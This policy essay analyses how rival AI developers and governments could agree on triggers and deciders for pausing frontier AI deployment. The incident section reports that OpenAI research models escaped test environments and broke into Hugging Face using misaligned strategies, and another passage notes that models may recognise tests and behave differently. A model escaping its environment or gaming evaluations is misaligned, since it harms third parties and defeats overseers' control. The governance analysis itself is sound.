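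California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report when it deploys a new model trained with more than 10^26 operations. In 2025 the law firm Orrick, in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, expected more models to cross that threshold over time. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations. A model below the threshold may therefore need no report, even if it is more capable than one above it.

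The LessWrong user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called the disclosure bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out in reply that the word "most" allows for Anthropic's strongest models having used more. Even so, the threshold is already outdated for a law that took effect in January 2026. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 10^25 in two years. Drafters could keep lowering the threshold, but each reduction would cover more small developers. A developer could also stay under it by training a small model on a large one's answers, and the parties would have to agree whose compute counts.

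### Dangerous capabilities

A capability trigger is based on what a model can do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one kind of test in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with the model's help and some without. If 10 in 100 succeed without the model and 30 in 100 succeed with it, the model has raised the success rate by 20 percentage points. The agreement has to specify in advance whether that increase is too large.

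Developers run most of these tests and can get a low score by giving the model few attempts, withholding useful tools, or testing a version that refuses dangerous requests. Outside testers with little access may do no better. The 2024 post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* warned that such testers could miss abilities that ordinary users, with far more time, would later find. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. These tests can therefore give strong evidence that a model has a capability, but only weak evidence that it is safe.

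Tests also become less useful as models approach the maximum score. Understanding AI traces scores on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5% of the exam's questions contain errors, so a model cannot score much above 93% without cheating. A trigger set at 95% in 2020 would have seemed cautious, but no model would have reached it.

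SB 53 lets companies choose their own tests. A California State Assembly analysis from July 2025 describes amendments that would have made developers disclose when a model exceeded their capability thresholds. According to a later Assembly analysis, the bill prescribes no particular standard, and developers need only explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) defends this approach as a way to collect evidence before writing stricter rules. But two rivals that each chose their own tests would have no common trigger.

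### Probability of harm

People fear harm, so an agreement could limit its probability. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk by the size of the damage, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion, but sets no probability above which a developer must stop. Aviation regulators want a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system to be rarer than about once in a billion flight hours. They can estimate that rate from decades of flights and component tests, but nobody has comparable data on AI models that do not exist yet.

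The number therefore comes from judgment. Alder put the danger at 10% and Birch put the same danger at 40%, and neither could prove the other wrong. Under a 20% limit, Alder would proceed and Birch would accuse it of a breach. A developer that wants to proceed can commission several estimates and use the lowest, or write a persuasive safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough.

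A limit on the probability of disaster stays relevant longer than the other triggers, since a 1% chance will mean the same in ten years. But the agreement must also cap the total risk across deployments. If a developer makes 20 deployments that each carry a 1% risk, the chance of at least one disaster is about 18%.

### Rate of progress

Some company frameworks already contain speed triggers. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, self-improvement counted as critical if AI produced a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (for example, in four weeks) and sustained that pace for several months. Anthropic's 2025 policy set a threshold at two years of average progress within one year. Anthropic estimated that effective compute, which adjusts for better algorithms, had grown about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024, so the threshold was roughly 1,000-fold growth in one year.

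Outsiders can measure the speed of public AI progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score grew almost twice as fast over its latest two years of data as over the two years before. A trigger set in 2023 at double the then-usual rate would therefore soon have been close to going off constantly.

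The choice of period matters just as much. *Over eight months of progress in two* says that Anthropic's Mythos Preview represented at least half a year of normal progress in two months. Half a year in two months is three times the normal rate, but if progress was normal for the other ten months, the average for the year is only a third faster than normal. A trigger set at double the normal rate would not go off. A short period is also a problem, because the scores are imprecise. Epoch's range for Google's Gemini 3 Pro ran from about 151.5 to 158.4. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* uses a trend of 16.6 points a year, taken from Epoch, and at that rate the range covers about five months of progress.

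A developer can also hide how fast it is progressing by delaying releases. The public index covers only released models, and the most important acceleration would happen inside the company.

### Incidents and the Hugging Face breach

An incident trigger applies only after something has gone wrong. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws that include incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California and 72 hours in New York. Victims can often see an incident, so the developer does not control all the evidence. The drawback is that the warning may come only when the harm does. Developers also have a reason not to look closely for incidents, and to classify any they find as something else.

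OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and the incident is a test case for several definitions of a risky deployment. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the breach mainly to a highly capable research model for internal use only. An agreement covering only public releases would have placed no duty on OpenAI before the breach, or afterwards unless it released the model.

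Extending the agreement to internal use would not have been enough, because OpenAI's models were taking a cybersecurity test when they broke into another company. Drafters naturally exempt tests because they want developers to run more of them. Alder and Birch exempted safety tests from their 90-day wait, so OpenAI could have kept to those terms during the break-in.

An incident trigger might have helped, because there were warning signs before the breach. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that, weeks earlier, OpenAI missed or failed to act on signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping their test environments. But the trigger's wording would have mattered. SB 53 counts a loss of control over a model as a critical incident if it causes death or injury, and a trigger with the same wording would not have covered the breach, because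 nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. A trigger that covered only "misalignment incidents" would have applied late, because OpenAI first treated the breach mainly as a security problem and only later concluded that the models had used misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

### A wait of 60 to 90 days

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a trigger for restricting the use that worries Anthropic most, which is letting a model help build its successor. A company that trained a model much stronger than its predecessors would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it this way. During the wait, the company could study the model while its staff and older models continued research. Amodei wants this in legislation, as a speed limit to prevent AI from improving itself without human control.

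The cost of waiting depends on how useful the new model is. If it would make research k times as fast as the old one does, a wait of W days sets the company back by

W × (1 − 1/k)

days of work at the new speed. A 90-day wait costs about 8 days if the new model is 10% faster, 45 days if it is twice as fast and 72 days if it is five times as fast. The rule is therefore cheap while AI contributes little to research and becomes expensive as self-improvement takes off, which is when it is supposed to work. It also limits how often one model can help to build a stronger one that then does the same, to about six times a year with a 60-day wait and four with a 90-day wait. It does not limit how large each step can be.

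Most of the difficulty is in defining the terms. A company could release a series of modest improvements, none of them "much stronger" than the one before. Developers often keep training a model for months, so it isn't obvious when the waiting period should start. "Helping to build" might include writing code, but also judging experiments or producing training data for an older model that is allowed to do research. The company can also save up ideas during the wait and use them all on the day it ends, a build-up that analysts call an overhang.

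Companies can try the idea without a law. Faisal reports that Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks in late November 2026 because of similar concerns. Amodei's rule, by contrast, restricts what a finished model may do.

### Limits measured by perplexity

In the same month, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure. Developers would agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross each one until they can understand and monitor AI well enough (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, adopted the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

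Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. The tester shows the model a passage it has never seen, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and records the probability p that it gave to each token that actually came next. For N tokens,

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

and a lower figure is better. A model that gave every correct token a 50% chance would score 0.69. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when models reach about 0.68 to 0.7, without knowing what they will be. Researchers also call this measure pretraining loss, because pretraining is the stage at which a model learns to predict text.

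Perplexity has an advantage over compute as a trigger. A better algorithm can produce a stronger model without using more compute, but perplexity falls if the algorithm improves prediction. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reproduces a personal comment making this point by a staff member at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Perplexity also doesn't require a list of dangers, so it can apply to abilities that nobody has thought to test.

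Comparing companies is harder, because each divides text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-word passage equally well overall, but one splits it into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700. If the first scores 0.70 per token, the second scores about 0.54 and appears far closer to the limit. The parties can fix this by dividing by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026) think a third party could easily prepare a shared set of test passages.

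The objection that Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, raised on 4 December goes deeper. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his own company's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. But loss ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks such as coding and science problems and is rewarded for success. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, and Faisal gives the figures:

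| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |

A cap on loss at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o3 on the same base model as GPT-4o and improved its products for 18 months through later training alone, which explains the gap between the two models. Kaplan warns that a cap on loss would push companies to rely even more on reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own.

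Ivanov tried to estimate how much progress would continue under a cap, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. At a fixed perplexity, their capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, 52% of the 13.3-point trend for the best open models. If the same held for the leading companies, which Ivanov calls "far from given", a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. A company barred from better pretraining might also put more effort into other ways of improving its models.

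Perplexity is easy to game too. Larsen and colleagues observe that a model trained never to produce the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, because it assigns zero probability to any word containing that letter, yet could still be extremely capable. Auditors would spot that trick, but they would have more trouble with a company that trained its model to predict several tokens at once, which might raise its measured perplexity for good reasons. Larsen and colleagues still favour a cap as a first standard that the parties could improve, provided a reasonable third party rules on such cases. Pachocki's post does not name a third party for this role.

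The word "evolving" may be the weakest part of OpenAI's proposal. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the plan a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh on Pachocki's version, which keeps a limit in place until developers reach a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's method of monitoring a model's written reasoning. But if the companies that want to cross the limit also decide whether they have reached the milestone, there will be no limits in practice.

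Kaplan would replace the single limit with three measures: a capability score measured after all training, tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. These cover more of what people fear, but they also give the parties more to argue about, and estimating the research speedup requires access to a company's internal work.

### Why no text covers every case

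Economists call an agreement that does not settle every possible case an incomplete contract. The theory, which helped Oliver Hart win a Nobel prize in 2016, starts from the fact that people cannot foresee everything, cannot describe all that they foresee, and cannot always prove to a judge what they both know. When the contract does not settle a case, the outcome depends on who has the right to decide.

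Drafters can respond with a precise trigger or a broad one, and both have drawbacks. Suppose that 5 of the next 100 models will be dangerous, and that a precise trigger would stop 3 of them along with 5 safe models, while a broad trigger would stop all 5 along with 38 safe models. Under the broad trigger, 38 of 43 stoppages would be unnecessary, so a developer that disputed every one would usually be right. Its rivals would hear the same protest each time and struggle to recognise the five cases in which it was wrong.

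Vague promises have already caused disputes. The post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that Amodei had given the investor Dustin Moskovitz the impression that Anthropic would not "meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch", though Anthropic had made no firm public commitment. When Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, critics asked whether it had broken a promise. One commenter suggested that Anthropic might have an internal definition of "meaningfully" that the release satisfied. Outsiders could not check, because the supposed promise included no test for what counted as a meaningful advance.

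The text can also be updated later, but only if someone has the power to do it. An early version of SB 53 let California's attorney general adjust which developers the law covered. *SB53 APCP analysis September 2025* (2025) records that the legislature removed that power and had the Department of Technology send lawmakers recommendations instead. In an agreement between rivals, every party must consent to an update, and the leading company will rarely accept a stricter trigger. Renegotiation brings back the commitment problem that the early agreement was meant to avoid.

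### One trigger and three cases

Alder and Birch can now rewrite their agreement. A developer must begin a 75-day wait when any of its models, finished or still in training, does one of the following:

1. completes 100 of the 200 research tasks unaided;
2. scores at least 8 points more on a shared capability index than the developer's strongest model that has already completed a wait;
3. enters a computer system, in testing or in use, that the developer did not authorise it to enter.

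During the wait, the developer may run the model only for safety tests, on machines with no outside connection. The 8-point threshold is slightly larger than the 7-point range of error in Epoch's score for Gemini 3 Pro. At the recent trend of 16.6 points a year, it would trigger a wait about twice a year. The increase is measured from the last model to complete a wait, so a developer can't avoid waiting by making many small improvements.

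A company might improve its models only through reinforcement learning, as OpenAI did. If GPT-4o, at 127, were the starting point, o1, at 142.5, would have triggered a wait. A perplexity limit would not have triggered one. But o1 would then have become the new starting point, and o3, at 149, would have been 1.5 points short of the next trigger. OpenAI could have used o3 at once unless it completed 100 of the research tasks.

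If the Hugging Face breach happened again, the third condition would apply as soon as a model escaped its test environment and entered another system without permission. The developer would then have to move its tests to isolated machines, which would probably prevent a break-in at another company weeks later. The condition works only if someone at the developer notices and reports the escape, and OpenAI missed several of its warnings.

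The draft does not cover a small model that Alder trains on biological data. The model is poor at AI research, scores low on the general index and never leaves Alder's machines, but it can help a novice make a virus more contagious. Alder could add a biology test, though the next danger might come from chemistry or from something nobody has thought of. Birch instead suggests covering any model that either laboratory reasonably believes could cause more than 50 deaths. This would include the biology model, but it would also let Birch delay any Alder product for 75 days by claiming to be worried, unless someone both laboratories trust could decide whether the worry was reasonable.

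## Deciding when deployment is legitimate, and who decides

Alder and Birch still need someone to decide whether Birch's worry about the biology model is reasonable. Even if tests showed the model was safe, Birch might object to Alder's plans for it, such as helping a government sort its citizens by their genes. If a model were meant only for cancer research, almost everyone would welcome that use, but Alder might not have tested the model properly.

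An agreement has to settle whether a system is safe enough and, separately, whether the people affected accept its uses. Triggers such as capability scores and incident reports mostly concern safety. They cannot settle whether a use is acceptable, because two governments can agree on every fact about a system and still want different things from it.

### The short reflection

The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord have suggested that humanity should at some point spend a long time working out its values before it does anything irreversible, a period they call the long reflection. In the usual account, this reflection comes after advanced AI arrives. The proposed "short reflection" would do part of this work earlier, with states negotiating an AI system's permitted uses and goals before anyone deploys it.

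The resulting agreement would have two main clauses. One would bar states from deploying an advanced system until they had proved it was aligned, meaning that it pursues the goals its developers intend. Governments could easily accept this in principle, since hardly any want to lose control of their own AI. But nobody knows how to prove that a frontier model is aligned, so the clause, taken literally, would forbid every deployment.

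The other clause would cover uses and goals. Medical research, clean energy and animated films would probably cause little dispute. Almost every state would reject an AI that promoted Nazism or the worship of North Korea's ruling family. Many other uses could benefit everyone but also give an advantage to whoever controls them. Research in fundamental physics, for example, might lead to a new source of energy or a new weapon. States would also disagree about human enhancement, copying minds into computers and giving legal rights to digital people.

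The disputed uses include preventing catastrophe, which many safety researchers would rank first. A rival could believe the deployer's motive was sincere and still feel less secure. An AI that could reliably stop a nuclear war might have to stop missiles, and a state that can stop its rival's missiles can attack without fear of retaliation. An AI that searched for engineered viruses everywhere would have to monitor laboratories in countries that had not agreed to this. Even asteroid defence is suspect, because a machine that can push an asteroid away from Earth might also be able to push one towards it.

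A list of permitted uses also suits single-purpose machines better than current AI. The same model can design a drug or plan a cyberattack, so the agreement would have to restrict what people ask the model to do, which is much harder for outsiders to observe than whether the model exists. States would probably agree on a few broad prohibitions sooner than on a full list of permissions. And since only states would negotiate, a minority within a large country could be deeply affected without taking part in the negotiations.

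### Legitimacy by outcome and by procedure

States that cannot agree on a list could still agree on who will decide the disputed cases. A deployment can be legitimate by outcome, because it meets agreed standards, or by procedure, because an authorised body approved it. For example, a developer that secretly used a well-tested model to find a vaccine might meet every standard without asking anyone for approval. Conversely, a legislature could approve a surveillance system after a proper debate, even though the system horrified the neighbouring country it targeted.

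The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* describes a procedure in which Congress would have to approve the government's own major AI systems, roughly as the Senate confirms senior officials. Soldiers and civil servants now limit what a president can do, because many of them have values and interests that differ from the president's. Replacing them with AI systems would remove that check.

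In an agreement between rivals, procedure has a practical advantage over standards because everyone can see whether the body gave its approval, while the parties might argue for months about whether a system met a standard. A body can also rule on uses that nobody foresaw. But a party that loses several rulings in a row may stop accepting the body's authority. Standards written in advance give such a party some protection against arbitrary decisions.

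The legislative framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June combines the two. It would let a government agency act against a developer on four grounds. Three are procedural: the developer did not publish the required reports, its evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, or the evaluator had too little time or access. The fourth is that the developer's own risk assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe. Anthropic suggests several safeguards against overreach, one of which would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk. If a qualified evaluator with good access wrongly concluded that a model was safe, and the developer agreed, the agency could not act.

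### Four possible deciders

The decider could be the developer, an auditor that the rivals appoint together, a national regulator or an international body. They compare roughly as follows:

| Decider | What it knows | Whom it answers to | How fast it can rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The most | Its owners | Hours |
| Joint auditor | What the developer shows it | Both rivals | Days or weeks |
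| National regulator | What the law makes developers disclose | Its government and courts | Hours in an emergency, otherwise weeks or months |
| International body | What its members pass on | Its members | Probably months |

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, would leave the decision with developers (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). When Anthropic and OpenAI sought government help with slowing down in September 2026, Sacks replied that they were the frontier and could simply agree not to build superintelligence (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). At the White House later that month, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).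 *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the accord's message to the companies as "police yourselves".

A developer's owners want revenue, and its foreign rivals have no say in what it does, but its staff are a partial check. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, write that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies can no longer safely release their strongest internal models. Recruits also have some influence. When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and finds that those companies then take more interest in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic also draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence, and that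 its own safety practices are still far from adequate.

An auditor would depend less on one company's interests. But a developer that chose its own auditor could look for the most lenient one, which Anthropic calls "evaluator shopping". Anthropic suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and, in high-stakes cases, assign the best ones to developers at random. It would also help if Alder and Birch appointed an auditor jointly, since Birch would not accept one who favoured Alder, though they might agree on one who was lenient to both.

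Money is another threat to an auditor's independence. Karpf notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators who earned a fifth as much as the developer's staff working beside them would eventually apply for jobs there. If they earned the same, the money would probably come from the developer's own backers. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse. Anthropic's framework suggests paying evaluators from a common industry fund and requiring a waiting period before they can work for a developer. These measures would address much of the problem.

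Even a well-paid, independent auditor may have no power to block a deployment. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's June 2026 proposal lacked this power. Alder and Birch could give it to their auditor by contract, which would let the auditor rule on the safety of the biology model. But they could not authorise the auditor to decide on the public's behalf which uses are acceptable, because they have no such authority themselves.

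### A regulator that can block release

Governments have a better claim to that authority. In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which oversees aircraft safety in the United States. A qualified third party would have to test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse the release of any model that posed an unacceptable risk.

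The power would extend only to those four risks, so the regulator could not reject a safe system because people objected to its purpose. Amodei concedes that regulators often lack the information they need and that legislation moves slowly. The framework would require developers to publish a risk report at least every six months, including on models they use only in-house if those are substantially riskier than the ones they sell. Anthropic accepts that the reports may need to become more frequent.

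The same month, the US government showed how quickly it could act without a new law. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with added safeguards. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) reports that officials then discovered a way to bypass the safeguards. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* reports that Anthropic disagreed with the decision but cut off all users.

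The department had used its export control powers, which cover access by foreigners, although an American could bypass the safeguards just as easily. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the European Union then lost access to Mythos, days after Anthropic had offered it. On 26 June, the government let selected American companies and agencies use Mythos 5, and four days later it lifted the restrictions. Chatham House adds that blocking a model just before release does nothing to slow development at the frontier.

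EFF, a digital rights group, says Anthropic resisted the government's demands to use the company's models to kill people autonomously or spy on Americans. The government then designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which would have barred agencies and their contractors from doing business with it, but a court suspended the sanctions. A regulator that answers to this government would hardly be neutral in judging which uses are acceptable.

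Anthropic's framework offers some protection against this. Under it, lawmakers could require the agency to treat equally capable models alike and to go to court before imposing a penalty, with temporary orders allowed for imminent catastrophes. These safeguards would help an American company but would do little to reassure the Chinese government, which has no more reason to trust an American regulator than the US government has to trust a Chinese one.

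An international body could answer to both governments. VandeHei and Allen report that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a call by Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact based on the principle that humans must always control AI. That principle would not settle disputes over particular uses, since people could remain in full control of an AI that shot down a rival's missiles. Chatham House thinks global governance has no chance without the United States, whose current government prefers bilateral partnerships. An international body would also depend on its members for information and consent, so it would probably be too slow to judge the safety of each new model. It could leave that to auditors and national regulators and concentrate on judging uses, since one country's approval of a use would not convince other countries.

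### Who should write the rules?

Karpf's main objection to Amodei's plans is that the AI industry should not set its own pace. Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere, but argues that all the proposals benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them when they get in its way. Amodei cites bank supervisors as a precedent for embedded evaluators, but those supervisors work inside banks because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Karpf expects the AI industry to capture its monitors if they lack that backing.

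Karpf overstates how far Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself. In the essay Karpf criticises, Amodei called on governments to make other companies admit evaluators too. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Amodei's November essay warned against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves. But Anthropic could have too much influence over the law. In an October post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), Sacks said that a safety bill written by Anthropic was circulating in Congress.

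In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its dominance. Sacks made a similar accusation about the November plan, calling it "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's leaders bend regulation to their own advantage. Testing and audits are largely fixed costs, so large companies can absorb them more easily than small ones. If they cost $25 million a year, that would be 5% of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million and 0.05% for one that earns $50 billion.

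Anthropic can answer that its rules would exempt small developers. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* limits them to companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Most start-ups would meet neither financial test, however cheap computing became. Sacks warned that the October bill, which also uses the 10^25 threshold, would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. His warning is plausible only if the bill dropped the financial tests or set them much lower. The exemption also has a drawback, because users can download some small models and remove their safeguards.

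Sacks would rather rely on product liability, which makes companies pay for the harm their products cause. Constantin reports that Europe is moving the same way, with strict liability rules that will treat standalone software as a product from 9 December 2026. Amodei wants regulation as well as liability, and Mowshowitz quotes a passage saying that a company should remain liable even if it has obeyed every rule. Having both makes sense for the worst risks, because the threat of a lawsuit is a weak deterrent when the damage could exceed everything the company owns or leave no functioning court to hear the case.

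### Why talks can fail when everyone would gain

Rivals that trust the same decision-maker still have to agree on the terms it will apply. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* explains how negotiations can fail even when a deal would benefit everyone. The Center is mainly concerned with AI systems that bargain with each other, but the same problems affect the people who build them.

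One obstacle to agreement is private information. Suppose two states can share benefits worth 10 if they agree. Without a deal, the leading state would get 3. The follower would get 5 if its secret AI project is going well and 2 if it isn't, and the leader thinks there is a 70% chance that it isn't. Assume the follower accepts any offer that at least matches what it would get without a deal. If the leader offers 5, the follower will accept and the leader keeps 5. If the leader offers 2, it has a 70% chance of keeping 8 and a 30% chance of ending up with 3, which averages 6.5. The leader therefore does better on average by offering 2, even though this leaves a 30% chance of no agreement.

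The leader therefore offers 2. If the follower's project is going well, the talks collapse and the two states get 8 between them instead of 10. The follower cannot prevent this by saying that its project is going well, because it would say the same if the project were failing. It could show the leader its project, but that might reveal the secrets that make the project valuable.

Talks can also fail without any secrets, if the two sides have different ideas of a fair split. Suppose the states are considering two deals. Under "deploy when ready", each may use its AI for medicine and energy research as soon as the system passes agreed tests. Under "deploy together", both wait until both systems have passed. Everyone knows what each option is worth:

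| | Leader | Follower | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Deploy when ready | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| Deploy together | 6 | 5 | 11 |

The states should deploy when ready if the fair deal is the one with the largest total, and deploy together if it is the one with the most equal split. Both rules are reasonable, and each state can sincerely believe in the one that favours it. If both refuse to give way, each gets 2, which is worse for both than either deal.

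A state may refuse an offer that is better than nothing because a state that accepts every such offer is easy to exploit. If the states negotiate repeatedly, holding out can also leave a state better off. Suppose the leader insists on deploying when ready. By refusing for one round, the follower gets 2 instead of 4. If the leader then gives way, the follower gains 1 in every later round and is ahead after three. Similarly, if the follower insists on deploying together, the leader would lose 4 by refusing for one round, but if the follower then gave way, the leader would gain 3 in every later round and be ahead after two. Each can therefore hope that the other will give way first.

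An arbitrator would also need a fairness rule, so the states would have to agree on that first. The Center calls this "incompatibility problems all the way down". Tossing a coin between the deals would give the leader 7.5 on average and the follower 4.5, which is much better for both than no deal. But the leader could object that the coin might land on the deal with the smaller total, and the follower could object that the averages are still unequal.

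Ideas of fairness vary in practice. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and neither player gets anything if the other refuses. The Center cites research in which average offers from Western university students were usually 42% to 48%, while average offers in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%. Governments have advisers and far more at stake, so this is only weak evidence about how they would bargain.

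Developers could avoid some of these conflicts by building a single system together. The Center thinks a joint project would also be harder to back out of than an agreement to build compatible systems. But the developers would have to merge their teams and agree on what the system was for, and the Center expects rival national projects to be especially reluctant to do this.

The Center argues that the uncertainty which makes rivals more willing to sign early also eases disputes about fairness, because neither side yet knows which deal will favour it. If each of the two states has an even chance of becoming the leader, each can expect 6.5 from deploying when ready and 5.5 from deploying together, so both prefer to deploy when ready and have no dispute about fairness. They continue to agree as long as each thinks its chance of leading is above one in four. A state that thinks its chance is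 lower will insist on deploying together.

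## Promises, contracts and laws that bind companies

The legal form of companies' agreements determines who can go to court over a breach, what the court can order and how long that takes. These forms range in strength from a pledge on a company's website, which perhaps nobody can enforce, to a statute that lets a regulator take a model off the market.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that was close to building AGI, and to help it instead. Such a project could not sue if OpenAI broke this promise. In American law, a promise usually becomes a contract only if the other side gives something in return, and no project gave OpenAI anything. OpenAI also left the specifics to "case-by-case agreements", and courts seldom enforce a promise to agree on something later.

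OpenAI's newer principles omit the promise, but the Charter was still on the company's website in June 2026. California and Delaware have also given the Charter some legal standing. Their attorneys general set conditions when OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the new corporation to publish the Charter. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) goes slightly further, listing the use of the Charter's principles among OpenAI's commitments.

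An attorney general could therefore argue that OpenAI was competing with a project it had promised to help. The case would probably take years, and the judge would have to decide whether the rival shared OpenAI's values and what counted as "assisting" it. Few judges would want to order a company to help its competitor.

### Safety frameworks and their exits

The safety frameworks that companies published after the Seoul summit are more specific than the Charter, but some let a company relax its safeguards in response to competitors. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows this if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy contained a similar provision.

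Companies have a good reason to want an exit that lets them lower their safeguards when a competitor does. If one laboratory, Birch, races, its rival Alder does better by racing too than by holding back alone. But exits can also spread a single lapse. Suppose each laboratory may lower its safeguards to the other's level. If Birch releases one poorly protected model by mistake and Alder relaxes its safeguards to match, Birch has no reason to restore its own. Safeguards are then lower at both laboratories, even though Alder has kept to its framework.

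In February 2026 Anthropic made what Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the most significant update yet to its policy. The 2024 version had kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Semafor describes the old rule as a binary trigger, under which Anthropic would stop training at a certain threshold unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe.

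The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the responsible developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

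Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations:

- **It has a clear lead.** Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **Its competitors are careful.** Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

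This is how a cautious player would behave in an assurance game. But neither promise applies in a close race with even one careless competitor, which is when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. If Anthropic had four close competitors, and each independently had an 80% chance of being careful enough, all four would be careful enough only 41% of the time. The second promise would then usually not apply.

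The promises also take effect late, only once a model counts as highly capable. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. In July Anthropic clarified that the second condition is not met when AI greatly speeds up research but overall progress stays steady because other sources of progress are slowing down.

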